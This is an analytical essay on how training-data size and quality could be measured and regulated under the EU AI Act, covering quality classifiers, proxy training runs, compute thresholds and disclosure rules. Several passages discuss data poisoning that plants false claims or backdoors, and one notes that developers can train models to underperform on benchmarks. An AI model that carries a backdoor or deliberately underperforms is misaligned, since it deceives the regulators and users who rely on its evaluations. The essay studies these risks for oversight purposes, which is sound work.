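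Rewriting web pages with another model does not reliably remove such flaws. In the team's tests, rewriting eliminated gibberish and other unnatural text but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. Rewritten training data could therefore contain a false claim in new wording, which a search for the original sentence would not find.

Shared data sources can turn many small, separate risks into one large one. Suppose that ten models each have a 1% chance of containing a flaw. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten have it is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If the flaw comes entirely from one shared source, that probability is 1%. The average number of flawed models is the same in both cases, but in the second, if one model has the flaw, they all do, so users cannot avoid it by switching to a competitor.

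Real models fall between these extremes. Developers filter Common Crawl differently, and the leading companies may also use their own web crawlers and private data. A shared source also has an advantage, because one correction can reach every developer that downloads the new version. But the correction doesn't fix models that are already trained, as the withdrawal of LAION-5B illustrates.

### Which of these harms count as systemic risk

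Shared flaws could help satisfy the AI Act's requirement that a systemic risk can spread at scale. The requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities is harder to meet. Backdoors come closest to meeting it, because the damage they can cause depends on what the model can do. A backdoor in a small chatbot may be only a nuisance, but one in an advanced model that controls software for thousands of companies could do enormous damage. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such an attack on a frontier model through its pretraining data, so this systemic risk is plausible but not established.

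Misaligned tendencies could qualify for the same reason, since deception is more dangerous from a highly capable agent than from a weak one. But there is less evidence connecting these tendencies to ordinary pretraining text, and evaluators can test for them directly.

Memorisation fits the definition of systemic risk poorly. Larger models memorise more, but much weaker models also memorise text, and most leaks harm particular people or copyright owners. Privacy and copyright law are better suited to these cases. The abuse images in LAION-5B are a grave harm, but an image generator does not need to match the most advanced models to produce such material. The AI Act's new ban covers the generation of such images without requiring a finding of systemic risk.

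Bias and propaganda are borderline cases of systemic risk, because the argument for including them would depend on a model's reach rather than its capabilities. The Commission would need evidence of serious effects in actual use, and the disputed tests of the Pravda network are not enough.

An official trying to identify cases that might pose a systemic risk would learn more from records of where the training text came from and which other models used it than from the data set's size or average quality.

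## Tests of the ways to measure data quality

Annex XIII does not specify how to measure data quality, but developers have to judge it whenever they choose training data, and they have several ways to do so. Researchers have compared most of these measures with training results, so there is evidence on which ones work. The scaling-law parameter Q cannot replace them, because calculating Q for real text requires one of these measures.

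### Counting tokens, images and audio

Even the size of a data set is harder to state than the annex implies. The number of tokens depends on the tokenizer. A collection of 4 trillion characters contains 1 trillion tokens if the average token has four characters, and 1.25 trillion if it has 3.2:

(4 × 10¹²) / 4 = 1.00 × 10¹²

(4 × 10¹²) / 3.2 = 1.25 × 10¹²

Li and colleagues avoid this ambiguity for DataComp-LM by naming the tokenizer they used to count its 240 trillion tokens and also giving its compressed size, 370 terabytes. Size in bytes does not depend on a tokenizer, but it varies with the language. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for web pages, an English letter takes one byte, a Greek or Bulgarian letter takes two, and most Chinese characters take three.

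Repetition adds to the ambiguity, because a provider whose model reads 1 trillion unique tokens four times could truthfully report 1 trillion or 4 trillion. It can also hide how much text was filtered out. In one experiment, *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) kept the best 10% of its Arabic text and repeated it ten times, or kept the best 20% and repeated it five times. Both versions have about as many tokens as the unfiltered text, but only a tenth or a fifth as many unique tokens.

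The number of unique tokens depends on what counts as a duplicate. Li and colleagues removed duplicates within each of 100 separate parts of DCLM-Baseline. When they later ran a standard search for near-copies across the whole data set, it marked 85% of the documents for removal. In another test, the same web text yielded an estimated 3.9 trillion tokens when they looked for duplicates within each of 32 parts, and 1.3 trillion when they searched everything at once. Models trained on equal amounts of the two data sets had CORE scores of 40.6 and 41.7 respectively, so the smaller data set was slightly better. Document counts can also mislead, since about 600 million of the 5.2 billion documents in Dolma V1, another public collection, were empty.

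Images and audio have no natural unit. Many models divide an image into square patches and treat each one as a token. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels comes to 4,096 tokens with patches 16 pixels wide, or 1,024 tokens with patches 32 pixels wide. An hour of speech comes to 45,000 tokens at 12.5 per second, or 180,000 at 50 per second. Adding these counts to text tokens gives a total that is hard to interpret, so it would be clearer to report the number of images and the hours of audio separately.

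Synthetic text can inflate a count of unique tokens. If a developer rewrites 1 trillion tokens of web pages three times and keeps every version, it has about 4 trillion tokens. A search for duplicates would classify most of them as unique, although nearly all the facts come from the original trillion. A useful count would therefore have to separate human-written from generated text, and unique tokens from the total used in training, including repeats. It would also have to name the tokenizer and the method of finding duplicates.

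### Perplexity under a reference model

One way to score a document is to measure how well a reference model trained on good writing predicts it. The usual score is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the model's average loss per token. A typical probability of 5% per token gives a perplexity of 20. A perplexity filter keeps the documents with low scores, on the theory that they resemble the reference model's training text.

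Li and colleagues filtered training data by its perplexity under a small reference model trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. The filter raised the CORE score of 1.4-billion-parameter models from 27.5 to 29.0, a little over half the improvement from the best classifier. Perplexity therefore contains some information about how useful a text is for training.

Perplexity is a poor basis for comparing data sets because the score depends on the reference model. *SynthCoder* (2025), a paper on code completion, makes this point and describes building a separate filtered data set for each family of models. It also describes discarding the 5% of examples with the highest perplexity and the 5% with the lowest. A model learns little from text it can already predict, and very low perplexity can also be a sign of repetitive spam. A regulator could specify a reference model by law, but would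 then have to decide what counts as good writing.

A more indirect method finds web text that high-scoring models predict better than low-scoring ones do, and trains on more of it. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024) reports that this matched Li and colleagues' classifier without hand-picked examples of good text. Researchers still have to choose the benchmarks used to score the models, so the method measures how useful text is for those benchmarks.

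### Classifier scores

Quality classifiers have the best record of any score that works on single documents. They learn to tell a small set of good examples from ordinary web text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, worked out what an ideal classifier's score would mean:

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

p_good(x) is how common documents like x are among the good examples, and p_web(x) is how common they are on the web. A kind of document that is equally common in both gets 0.5, however well written it is. One that is ten times as common among the good examples gets 0.91, even if it is rare there. The classifier therefore rewards text for being unlike the rest of the web as well as for resembling the good examples.

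In experiments with 350-million-parameter models, stricter filtering usually raised scores on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC test. But it often made the models worse at predicting the good examples themselves, and with two of the example sets, the strictest filters gave worse predictions than no filter. The filters' quality scores predicted test results, but they did not measure resemblance to good text, which is what most people assume they measure.

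Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a stricter definition of quality. A model trained on the cleaner of two data sets should be better at predicting even messy text, because clean text is easier to learn from. Mixtures with known shares of clean and deliberately damaged documents passed this test, but data sets ranked by classifier score did not. The researchers conclude that the scores mostly capture style or subject.

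If quality classifiers respond to style, rewording a document should change its score. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style, with instructions to preserve the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 out of 5, and scores from two Nvidia classifiers rose more. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted at the usual threshold of 3. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

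Some of that rise may be justified, since rewritten pages can be better training text than the originals. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train any models to test whether theirs were. Even so, anyone with a language model can easily make such changes, so a high score is weak evidence that a page contains anything worth learning.

### Human ratings

One way to check all these scores is to ask people. Li and colleagues asked 16 AI researchers and graduate students to judge whether each of 499 web documents would be useful for training a language model. Three people rated each document, and all three agreed on 281 of them. For example, they agreed that a noodle recipe was good and that a page advertising a radio show was bad.

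The team then measured how well various automatic filters agreed with the raters' majority verdict, and compared this with the performance of models trained on each filter's output. They measured agreement as the probability that a filter scores a randomly chosen good document above a randomly chosen bad one. A filter that uses a language model to judge whether a page is useful agreed best with the raters, at about 82%, but the model trained on its output had a CORE score of only about 28.5. The best and worst of the simple fastText classifiers both had an agreement of about 73%, and models trained on the output of several of these classifiers scored above 31. On almost all the individual tests, agreement with the raters had no visible relationship to performance.

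The study by Li and colleagues is the most direct evidence that human judgement of a single document is a poor guide to its value in training. The study is small, and the researchers did not train a model on text that people had chosen. They suspect that human curators would pick too narrow a range of text. A person judging one page cannot see how many similar pages the collection already has.

People also rate pages differently from the models that developers use in their place. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had students rate 100 pages using the instructions that Hugging Face had given to Llama 3. The students' scores were 0.77 points lower on average. The pages were those whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for typical pages.

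### Diversity and duplication

Diversity statistics measure how varied a whole collection is, which ratings of single documents cannot do. Most of them first convert each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. A simple statistic is the average distance between pairs of documents. The more elaborate Vendi score can be read as the effective number of different documents. A collection of 100 identical texts scores 1, and a collection of 100 texts with nothing in common scores 100.

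Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, collected 21 measures of data diversity and found that they could give very different results for the same data. Researchers had used one name, Remote-Clique, for two different calculations. The team built sets of 10,000 items in which only one aspect of diversity changed at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the items covered them, or how different the topics were from each other. The most widely used measure, average pairwise distance, did worse than several others on all three. A statistic called graph entropy did best overall.

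That benchmark tests whether the measures detect diversity, but not whether diversity improves a model. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens, using different selections from the same web crawl. Their method picks documents that add something missing from those already chosen. It increased the Vendi score from 168 for a random selection to 204, but the average on seven language tests rose only from 47.7 to 48.2 when they kept half the text, and to 48.9 when they kept 40%. A model trained on the 40% kept by a quality classifier averaged 50.2. Diversity seems to help a little, though differences this small could partly be due to chance.

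Tests on fine-tuning data are no more encouraging. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that measures based on vocabulary correlate only weakly with performance. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) reports that, among features of the example answers, simple length correlated best with performance (0.73), ahead of a measure of information content (0.58).

Duplication statistics have similar limits. Li and colleagues applied different combinations of duplicate removal to the same 76 billion tokens and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each result. Without any removal, the CORE score was 24.7. One removed 26% of the tokens and raised the score to 26.8. Another removed 24% but raised it only to 25.0, and the most thorough removed 41% and also reached 26.8. Removing some duplicates clearly helped, but the share of duplicates was a poor guide to which data set was best.

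### Influence and attribution

Attribution methods work backwards from a trained model, estimating which training examples contributed most to a particular output. The most common kind, influence functions, estimates how the output would change if the developer retrained the model without a given example:

Influence = g(output)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(example)

g(example) is the gradient, which describes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on that example, and g(output) is the same for the output under study. H describes how the training loss curves around the model's final parameters. The influence is large when the changes that would help with the example would also help with the output. The formula assumes that training has settled at a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large models, and H is far too big to calculate exactly.

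In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three approximations in cases where they knew the right answer. They removed the sentences containing a particular fact or grammatical construction from the training data and trained a second model on the rest. They used it to identify questions that a model could answer only if it had trained on the removed sentences. They then checked whether the approximations would pick out those sentences in the complete data. On average, the examples rated highly influential were relevant, but many did not contain the fact or construction. The largest model was trained on 5.6 billion tokens. They also cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

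*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that an ordinary keyword search beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on selecting training data, finding unsafe examples and tracing facts, and found that no method was best at all three.

Finding unsafe examples is the task most relevant to risk. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and tested how well each method found them. The methods did much worse when the harmless conversations included refusals of dangerous requests, which look similar to the unsafe examples. Real training data contains many such refusals. According to *Influcoder* (2026), influence methods still beat simpler ones at this kind of task, but they need a separate gradient for every training example,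 which takes too much computation for the largest data sets. They also need a known bad output to start from, so they are more useful for investigating an incident than for rating a data set in advance.

### Small training runs

The most direct way to measure a data set's quality is to train a small "proxy" model on it and test how well the model performs, provided that data sets rank the same way at larger scales. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *DataDecide* by training models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 data sets. They ran each combination three times, producing 1,050 models.

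Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two data sets would be better at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a good result for roughly 2% of the larger models' compute, although the predictions were wrong for about 60 of the 300 pairs that 25 data sets make. Fitting a scaling law to several model sizes and extrapolating it took more work and did no better.

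The accuracy of the predictions varied widely between tests. Small models predicted the ranking on ARC-Easy with a tiny fraction of the compute, but predicting the ranking on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, took nearly the full amount. Programming was too hard for the small models, so their scores were uninformative. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability the models gave to correct solutions, about 80% of the predictions for programming were right. This did not work for mathematics, where predictions stayed close to chance. A proxy run therefore works only for skills that can be detected to some degree in a small model, and the capabilities that matter most for systemic risk may not be detectable at that scale.

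*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the result of comparing data sets with small proxy models can depend on the training settings. Researchers normally train every proxy with identical settings to make the comparison fair, but the best settings differ between data sets, and a developer will tune them before the real run. When the team compared DCLM-Baseline with a version that had stricter duplicate removal, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed which one performed better.

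They explain this with an approximation for the change in loss after one training step with learning rate η:

change in loss ≈ −a × η + b × η²

The number a is larger when training on the text changes the model in a way that also helps on the test text. The number b reflects the curvature of the loss and usually reduces the improvement. Suppose data set A has a = 10 and b = 100, while data set B has a = 8 and b = 20. At a learning rate of 0.01, A looks better because it lowers the loss by 0.090, compared with 0.078 for B. At 0.05, B looks better because it lowers the loss by 0.35, compared with 0.25 for A.

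The second term almost disappears at a very small learning rate, so Wang and colleagues recommend training proxies that way, even though the resulting models are poor. They tested the idea on 23 data sets, tuning the settings of the larger models separately for each one. The rank correlation between the proxies and the larger models was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at reduced rates.

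This is a considerable improvement, but a small learning rate mostly measures how closely the training text resembles the test text, so the choice of test text matters even more. The larger models had at most 1 billion parameters. No model saw any text twice, so the experiments could not detect the reversals that occur when a long training run exhausts a small, heavily filtered data set. The largest runs in DataDecide used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/14,000 of the AI Act's threshold.

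### Better for one purpose, worse for another

Even a perfect proxy run would measure data quality only for the tests given to the trained model. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently filtered versions of two public data sets. One filter removed text that a quality classifier had rated poorly, and another removed text that a toxicity classifier had flagged as insulting, obscene or threatening.

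Removing the 9% of C4 that the quality filter rated worst improved average question-answering results by 2.5%, but the models trained on quality-filtered text also produced more toxic output. The toxicity filter at its strictest setting, which kept 61% of the text, reduced toxic output but made question answering 2.7% worse and left the model less able to recognise toxic language. Which filter improved the data therefore depends on whether an official treats data as a predictor of capability or as a hazard.

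Books may be part of the explanation, because they are well edited but contain a lot of swearing and sexual content. Leaving them out of the other data set, The Pile, reduced toxic output by 6.2% and question-answering performance by 2.7%. Books cannot fully explain the result, though, because removing the best-rated text from C4 also made the output more toxic. The quality score was also poor at predicting which subjects would benefit from filtering. The classifier gave academic and biomedical text low ratings, yet the mildest filter improved performance on questions in those fields by more than 6%, while performance on questions about books got worse.

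The quality of the same text can also change over time. Longpre and colleagues trained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. Each model tended to do worse on material from other years, earlier or later, and fine-tuning on text from the period being tested did not fully correct this.

Ma and colleagues found a similar conflict between two skills. They trained models on web text selected either by a quality classifier or for variety, then tested them on language and on predicting computer code, where a lower loss is better.

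| Web text used for training | Average of seven language tests | Code loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 47.7 | 2.73 |
| Best 40% by classifier | 50.2 | 2.67 |
| 40% chosen for variety | 48.9 | 2.56 |

The classifier's selection was better for language and the varied selection was better for code, probably because the classifier had discarded many pages that contained code. Adding the same dedicated code data to both reduced the gap without closing it. The classifier's selection then had a code loss of 0.637 and a language score of 51.5, compared with 0.625 and 49.9 for the varied selection. Neither data set is better in general, so a single quality score would have to favour one skill over the other.

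### Five tests for a regulator

A measure that suits a developer may be useless to a regulator, who also needs to know about risk and to check the result without relying on the developer. The table shows how well each measure serves developers and regulators.

| Measure | Tracks capability? | Tracks risk? | Known before release? | Can an outsider check it? | Can a developer game it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
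| Token count | Weakly among recent models | No | Yes | Only with the data or training logs | Easily, by changing the tokenizer or counting rule |
| Perplexity | Somewhat | No | Yes | Yes, with a sample and a public reference model | Yes, by choosing the reference model |
| Classifier score | Fairly well on common tests | Poorly; toxic output can rise with it | Yes | Yes, with a sample and a public classifier | Easily, by rewording text |
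| Human ratings | No clear link | Only for harms visible in single documents | Yes, for a sample | Yes, with a sample | Yes, by choosing the sample or raters |
| Diversity statistics | Weakly | No evidence | Yes | Yes, with a sample | Yes, by choosing the statistic |
| Duplication statistics | Weakly | Partly, for memorisation | Yes | Only with most of the data | Yes, by redefining a duplicate |
| Influence methods | Mixed results | Partly, for known bad outputs | Yes, once the model exists | Only with the data and the model | Hardly tested |
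| Small training runs | Best of these, at small scale | Only for behaviour that small models show | Yes | Yes, with a large sample and some compute | Yes, through the sample or training settings |

A provider that wants to avoid designation could game these measures in either direction. If good data counts towards designation, the provider has a reason to make its data look small and poor, for example by reporting unique tokens instead of tokens seen, or by choosing a classifier that gives low scores to text on its main subject. If good data counts as a safeguard, it would want a high score.

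Several measures work on a sample, but duplication statistics do not. If a document appears twice in a data set, the chance that both copies end up in a random 1% sample is 1 in 10,000, so the sample would look almost free of duplicates even if every document in the data set appeared twice.

Small training runs are the most promising option for an official who wants to compare a provider's data with a public data set. Training a 150-million-parameter model of the kind used in DataDecide takes 15 billion tokens and about 1.35 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This would take roughly eight hours on one H100 at the chip speed implied by the Commission's example, but could take longer because small models tend to use chips less efficiently. The official would have to draw the sample, since a provider could hand over an unrepresentative one. The official would also need several runs to average out chance.

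The result would still reveal almost nothing about planted documents. A sample of 15 billion tokens is 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token data set. If someone had hidden 250 poisoned documents in the full set, which was enough to create a simple backdoor in the published experiments, the sample would contain 0.25 of them on average, and about 78% of samples would contain none.

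## How regulators count, document and inspect training data

The European Commission had to find a way to measure data size when it decided which models count as general-purpose. Recital 98 of the AI Act covers models with at least a billion parameters that were trained on "a large amount of data", but the Act does not specify the amount. The AI Office noted this in its April 2025 *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* and proposed a threshold for training compute, which reflects both parameters and data, rather than a number of tokens. A model that could generate text or images would normally count as general-purpose above 10²² FLOP.

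In July 2025 the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) raised the threshold to 10²³ FLOP. The Commission explained that several examples behind the first figure were models that universities and non-profits had trained purely for research. The change also altered the meaning of "a large amount of data". For a model with one billion parameters, the two thresholds correspond to these token counts:

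10²² / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹²

10²³ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³

The amount of data that counts as large for such a model therefore rose from 1.7 trillion tokens to 17 trillion in three months. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 170 billion tokens would now be enough, little more than half of what GPT-3 used.

The Commission's threshold can include a weaker model and leave out a stronger one, as two of its own examples show. Model A, which matches Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, falls just below the threshold. Model C, which matches Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, exceeds it, with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens giving 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Qwen3-0.6B scored about 53% on MMLU, compared with 69% for Phi-3-mini. Phi-3-mini's larger size probably explains much of the difference, and its carefully chosen data probably explains some of the rest. The Commission can still count a model below the threshold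 as general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of tasks.

Another example, Model G, trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. These numbers match those of Meena, a chatbot that Google described in 2020. The Commission counts this as 10 trillion tokens, which is correct for estimating compute. By Muennighoff's formula for repeated data, however, the model gained only about as much as it would have from 1 trillion new tokens. The guidelines do not settle whether an official applying Annex XIII should use 61 billion or 10 trillion.

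The AI Office at first gave some weight to the content of the training data. Under the consultation paper, a company could argue that a model trained only on computer code was too narrow to be general-purpose. The Commission dropped this example from the final guidelines, which count code as a form of text. A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks still falls outside the definition, whatever data it was trained on.

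### Why the Commission preferred compute

Microsoft supported the choice of compute over data in an unsigned paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. According to the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025), Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the economy ministry on 23 June 2025. Microsoft argued that data is a much less reliable proxy for capability than compute, because quality matters more than volume, and that methods for measuring either have significant gaps.

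The controlled experiments support Microsoft on the importance of quality. But if quality drives risk as well as performance, as Microsoft also wrote, a regulator who looks only at compute will miss an important source of risk. Microsoft proposed testing capabilities directly and using compute only until those tests improve. It also had a commercial reason to prefer compute, since a compute figure reveals less about a company's methods than a description of its data. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association to which Microsoft belongs, was less willing to accept compute, warning that a rigid threshold would create legal uncertainty about which companies the law covers (BSA, 2025).

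The fullest case for compute comes from Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre. They give four advantages:

- compute tracks capability, at least roughly;
- a developer can estimate it before training, so a regulator can know it before release;
- outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing trade secrets;
- it tracks cost, so it directs regulation at the companies with the most resources.

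Data size fully shares only one of these advantages, which is that developers know before training how many tokens they plan to use. Among recent models, it is a weak indicator of capability. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer rents but not how many tokens they process. Erben and colleagues note that developers may regard the size of their data sets as more sensitive than their hardware use. The number of tokens alone does not determine cost, which also depends on the size of the model.

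Erben and colleagues considered two alternatives to compute. A threshold based on training cost would measure nearly the same thing (they estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million), but regulators would have to adjust it as computing became cheaper. Benchmark scores measure capability more directly, but they are not available before training, and a developer can train a model to underperform. Erben and colleagues did not assess data size or quality, although Annex XIII, which they cite as a guide to other metrics, lists both just before compute.

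### Hooker's objection and the moving threshold

They do mention data quality in their reply to Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who criticised compute thresholds in 2024 while working at the Canadian company Cohere. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and capability is becoming less predictable, partly because small models now often outperform much larger ones. In her view, a threshold for training compute therefore does not account for other causes of capability, including data quality and better optimisation.

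Erben and colleagues accept that data quality matters a great deal, and they propose adjusting the threshold as better data reduces the compute needed for a given capability. This would work well if all developers improved their data at the same rate, but data quality differs between companies and the same threshold applies to all of them. If the Commission lowered the threshold twelvefold to match the gain that Patel and Han measured from better data, the new threshold would also cover companies that had used the same compute on much worse data.

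The study's main recommendation, by contrast, is to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because Erben and colleagues doubt that the AI Office could assess many more. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. A higher threshold is reasonable if the aim is to track the most advanced models, but it would not cover a smaller model that has caught up through better data.

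For that case, Erben and colleagues rely on the Commission's power of designation. This answers Hooker well, but it brings back the problem of Annex XIII, since the study offers no method for judging such a model's data. Their proposal to investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute could help. They meant it to catch false compute reports, but exceptionally good data might also explain such performance, and either would justify a closer look.

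### Counting the compute behind synthetic data

Synthetic data complicates this accounting because producing it uses compute before the final model's training begins. Erben and colleagues distinguish the compute used to train the model that generates the data, to run that model, and to train the final model on its output. They would generally leave out the first two, because other developers can reuse synthetic data just as they reuse human writing. They acknowledge, however, that Recital 111 explicitly includes synthetic data generation.

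They also raise the practical problem that two data sets of the same size can take very different amounts of compute to produce, because a developer might generate 10 answers or 100 and keep only the best. UltraFeedback, a preference data set they mention, used answers from 17 models, many with undisclosed training compute. Microsoft objected to counting any of this compute, arguing that a developer cannot isolate the part that produced the text in the final data set.

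The European Commission decided to count the compute for generating private synthetic data, including text that the developer later discards. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. The rule can make a large difference. Suppose a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token writes 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best tenth. At two operations per parameter, generation takes:

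2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is a fifth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Counting only the text that the developer kept would give 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a fiftieth of the threshold.

Publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. The compute used to train a larger model also does not count toward the total of a smaller model that imitates it, even though the smaller model benefits from that compute and the larger model's data. A company could therefore lower its total by releasing its synthetic data, or by training a small model to imitate a very expensive one. Both exceptions are practical, but they weaken compute as a combined measure of size and data.

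Providers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%. This tolerance partly addresses Microsoft's objection, because developers do not have to trace every synthetic document.

### What developers must disclose

Article 53 of the AI Act requires both a public summary of training data and more detailed technical documentation, which the AI Office can request.

The Commission published the template for the public summary on 24 July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*. In it, the provider lists its main data sources by type: public data sets, licensed and other private data, web pages, user data and synthetic data. For web pages, the provider names the domains that supplied the most content, normally the top 10%. It also describes how it respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal material.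 The template is mainly meant to help people such as copyright owners find out whether a developer used their work.

The public summary gives data size only as a broad range. For text, the provider chooses among less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000 and would include both GPT-3 and Chinchilla. All the models released since 2024 in the earlier comparison fall in the top range, so officials cannot use the summary to rank the most advanced models by data size. The summary also contains no measure of data quality.

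The technical documentation is much more useful for this purpose. Annex XI of the Act requires the provider to report the number of data points, where they came from, and how it obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered them. The provider must also describe its methods for detecting unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. An official could learn whether the provider removed duplicates, how strict its quality filter was, and perhaps whether it excluded hazardous biology data. The annex sets no standard test for any of these, so the details depend on the provider.

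The AI Office does not automatically receive this documentation. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists what providers should submit, including notifications of models with systemic risk, reports of serious incidents, and safety reports under the Code of Practice, but it does not list the technical documentation on training data. An official who suspected that a small model had unusually good data would therefore have to request it.

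Providers of open-source models can avoid some of the documentation duties if their models do not pose systemic risk, but they must still publish the public summary of their training data, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. They may leave gaps if information about the training data no longer exists or would be disproportionately difficult to recover, but they must disclose and justify the gaps.

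### Published summaries

Two early summaries show how little the size range reveals. Hugging Face published one for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters that learned from about 11 trillion tokens. The developers of Apertus, the Swiss family of open models, published another. Their largest model has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. Both belong in the top range for text, although the larger Apertus model took about 31 times as much training compute:

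6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (11.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Readers can learn far more about these two models from other documents. Hugging Face named the public data sets behind SmolLM3 and released their mixing proportions. The Apertus team released the software for rebuilding its data. With enough computing power, an outsider could count the unique tokens, search for duplicates or train a small model on a sample.

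The commercial developers of the most capable models have described their data much more generally. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic listed public web pages, private data from other companies, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to share them, and text it had generated itself. It did not give the amount or share of each. The list covers nearly the same categories as the EU template, and two data sets that fit it could have very different effects on a model's skill in biology or programming.

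### No known designation under Annex XIII

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model under Annex XIII as of December 2026. It has had the power to do so since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines. A designation should eventually become public, since Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

Enforcement has begun in other ways. Arab48 reported that in late August 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, about their safety and security measures, and that it was still reviewing the replies in October. The Commission did not name them, and such a request does not imply that a company has broken the law. That month, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of enforcement.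 Neither event showed how the Commission would weigh training data.

The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* reports that ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, well above the 45 million at which the strictest rules apply. The decision depended on that single number, which OpenAI had reported itself, and on the Commission's conclusion that ChatGPT works as a search engine. Annex XIII has no comparable figure for training data.

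The Commission may also have had little need to use the annex, because the most advanced models usually exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and their providers must notify it anyway. Designation would matter for a model that equals them with less compute. Its provider would have to comply as soon as the Commission informed it of the designation. It could request a reassessment only after six months, and only for reasons that had arisen since the decision. The Commission therefore has good reason to rely on strong evidence, such as test results, rather than a disputed judgement about data quality.

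Data quality is more likely to come up when a provider argues that its model should not be in the class. The European Commission strongly advises such a provider to include information about factors that could affect the model's capabilities, such as the number of training examples and how it selected and processed the data. For instance, a company could claim that it used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on poor data and so expected a mediocre model. The Commission would also look at actual or forecast benchmark scores, which would usually resolve the question more directly.

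Removing dangerous data is a weaker argument for leaving the systemic-risk class. If a model has high-impact capabilities, the Commission does not accept its provider's mitigations as a reason to find that it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission counts a filter for hazardous biology as a mitigation, the filter would help the provider meet its safety duties but would not exempt it from them. In practice, the Commission therefore treats good data as a possible sign of capability when it classifies a model and as a possible safeguard afterwards.

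### China's sampling tests

China has gone further than the EU in setting numerical tests for training data. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a set of security requirements for public generative AI services. Providers use it to prepare the safety assessment they need to register a service with the authorities.

The provider first checks each source of data and may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful under the document's definitions. It then tests the complete training data. People examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must pass. Software examines at least 10% of the data with keywords and classifiers, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

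A sample of 4,000 may seem small for a collection of billions of documents, but it is enough to estimate the share of bad ones. If 4% of all documents are unacceptable, the standard error is:

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 4,000) ≈ 0.003

A random sample would therefore usually give a result between 3.4% and 4.6%, whether the full data set had a million documents or ten billion, because the precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the data set.

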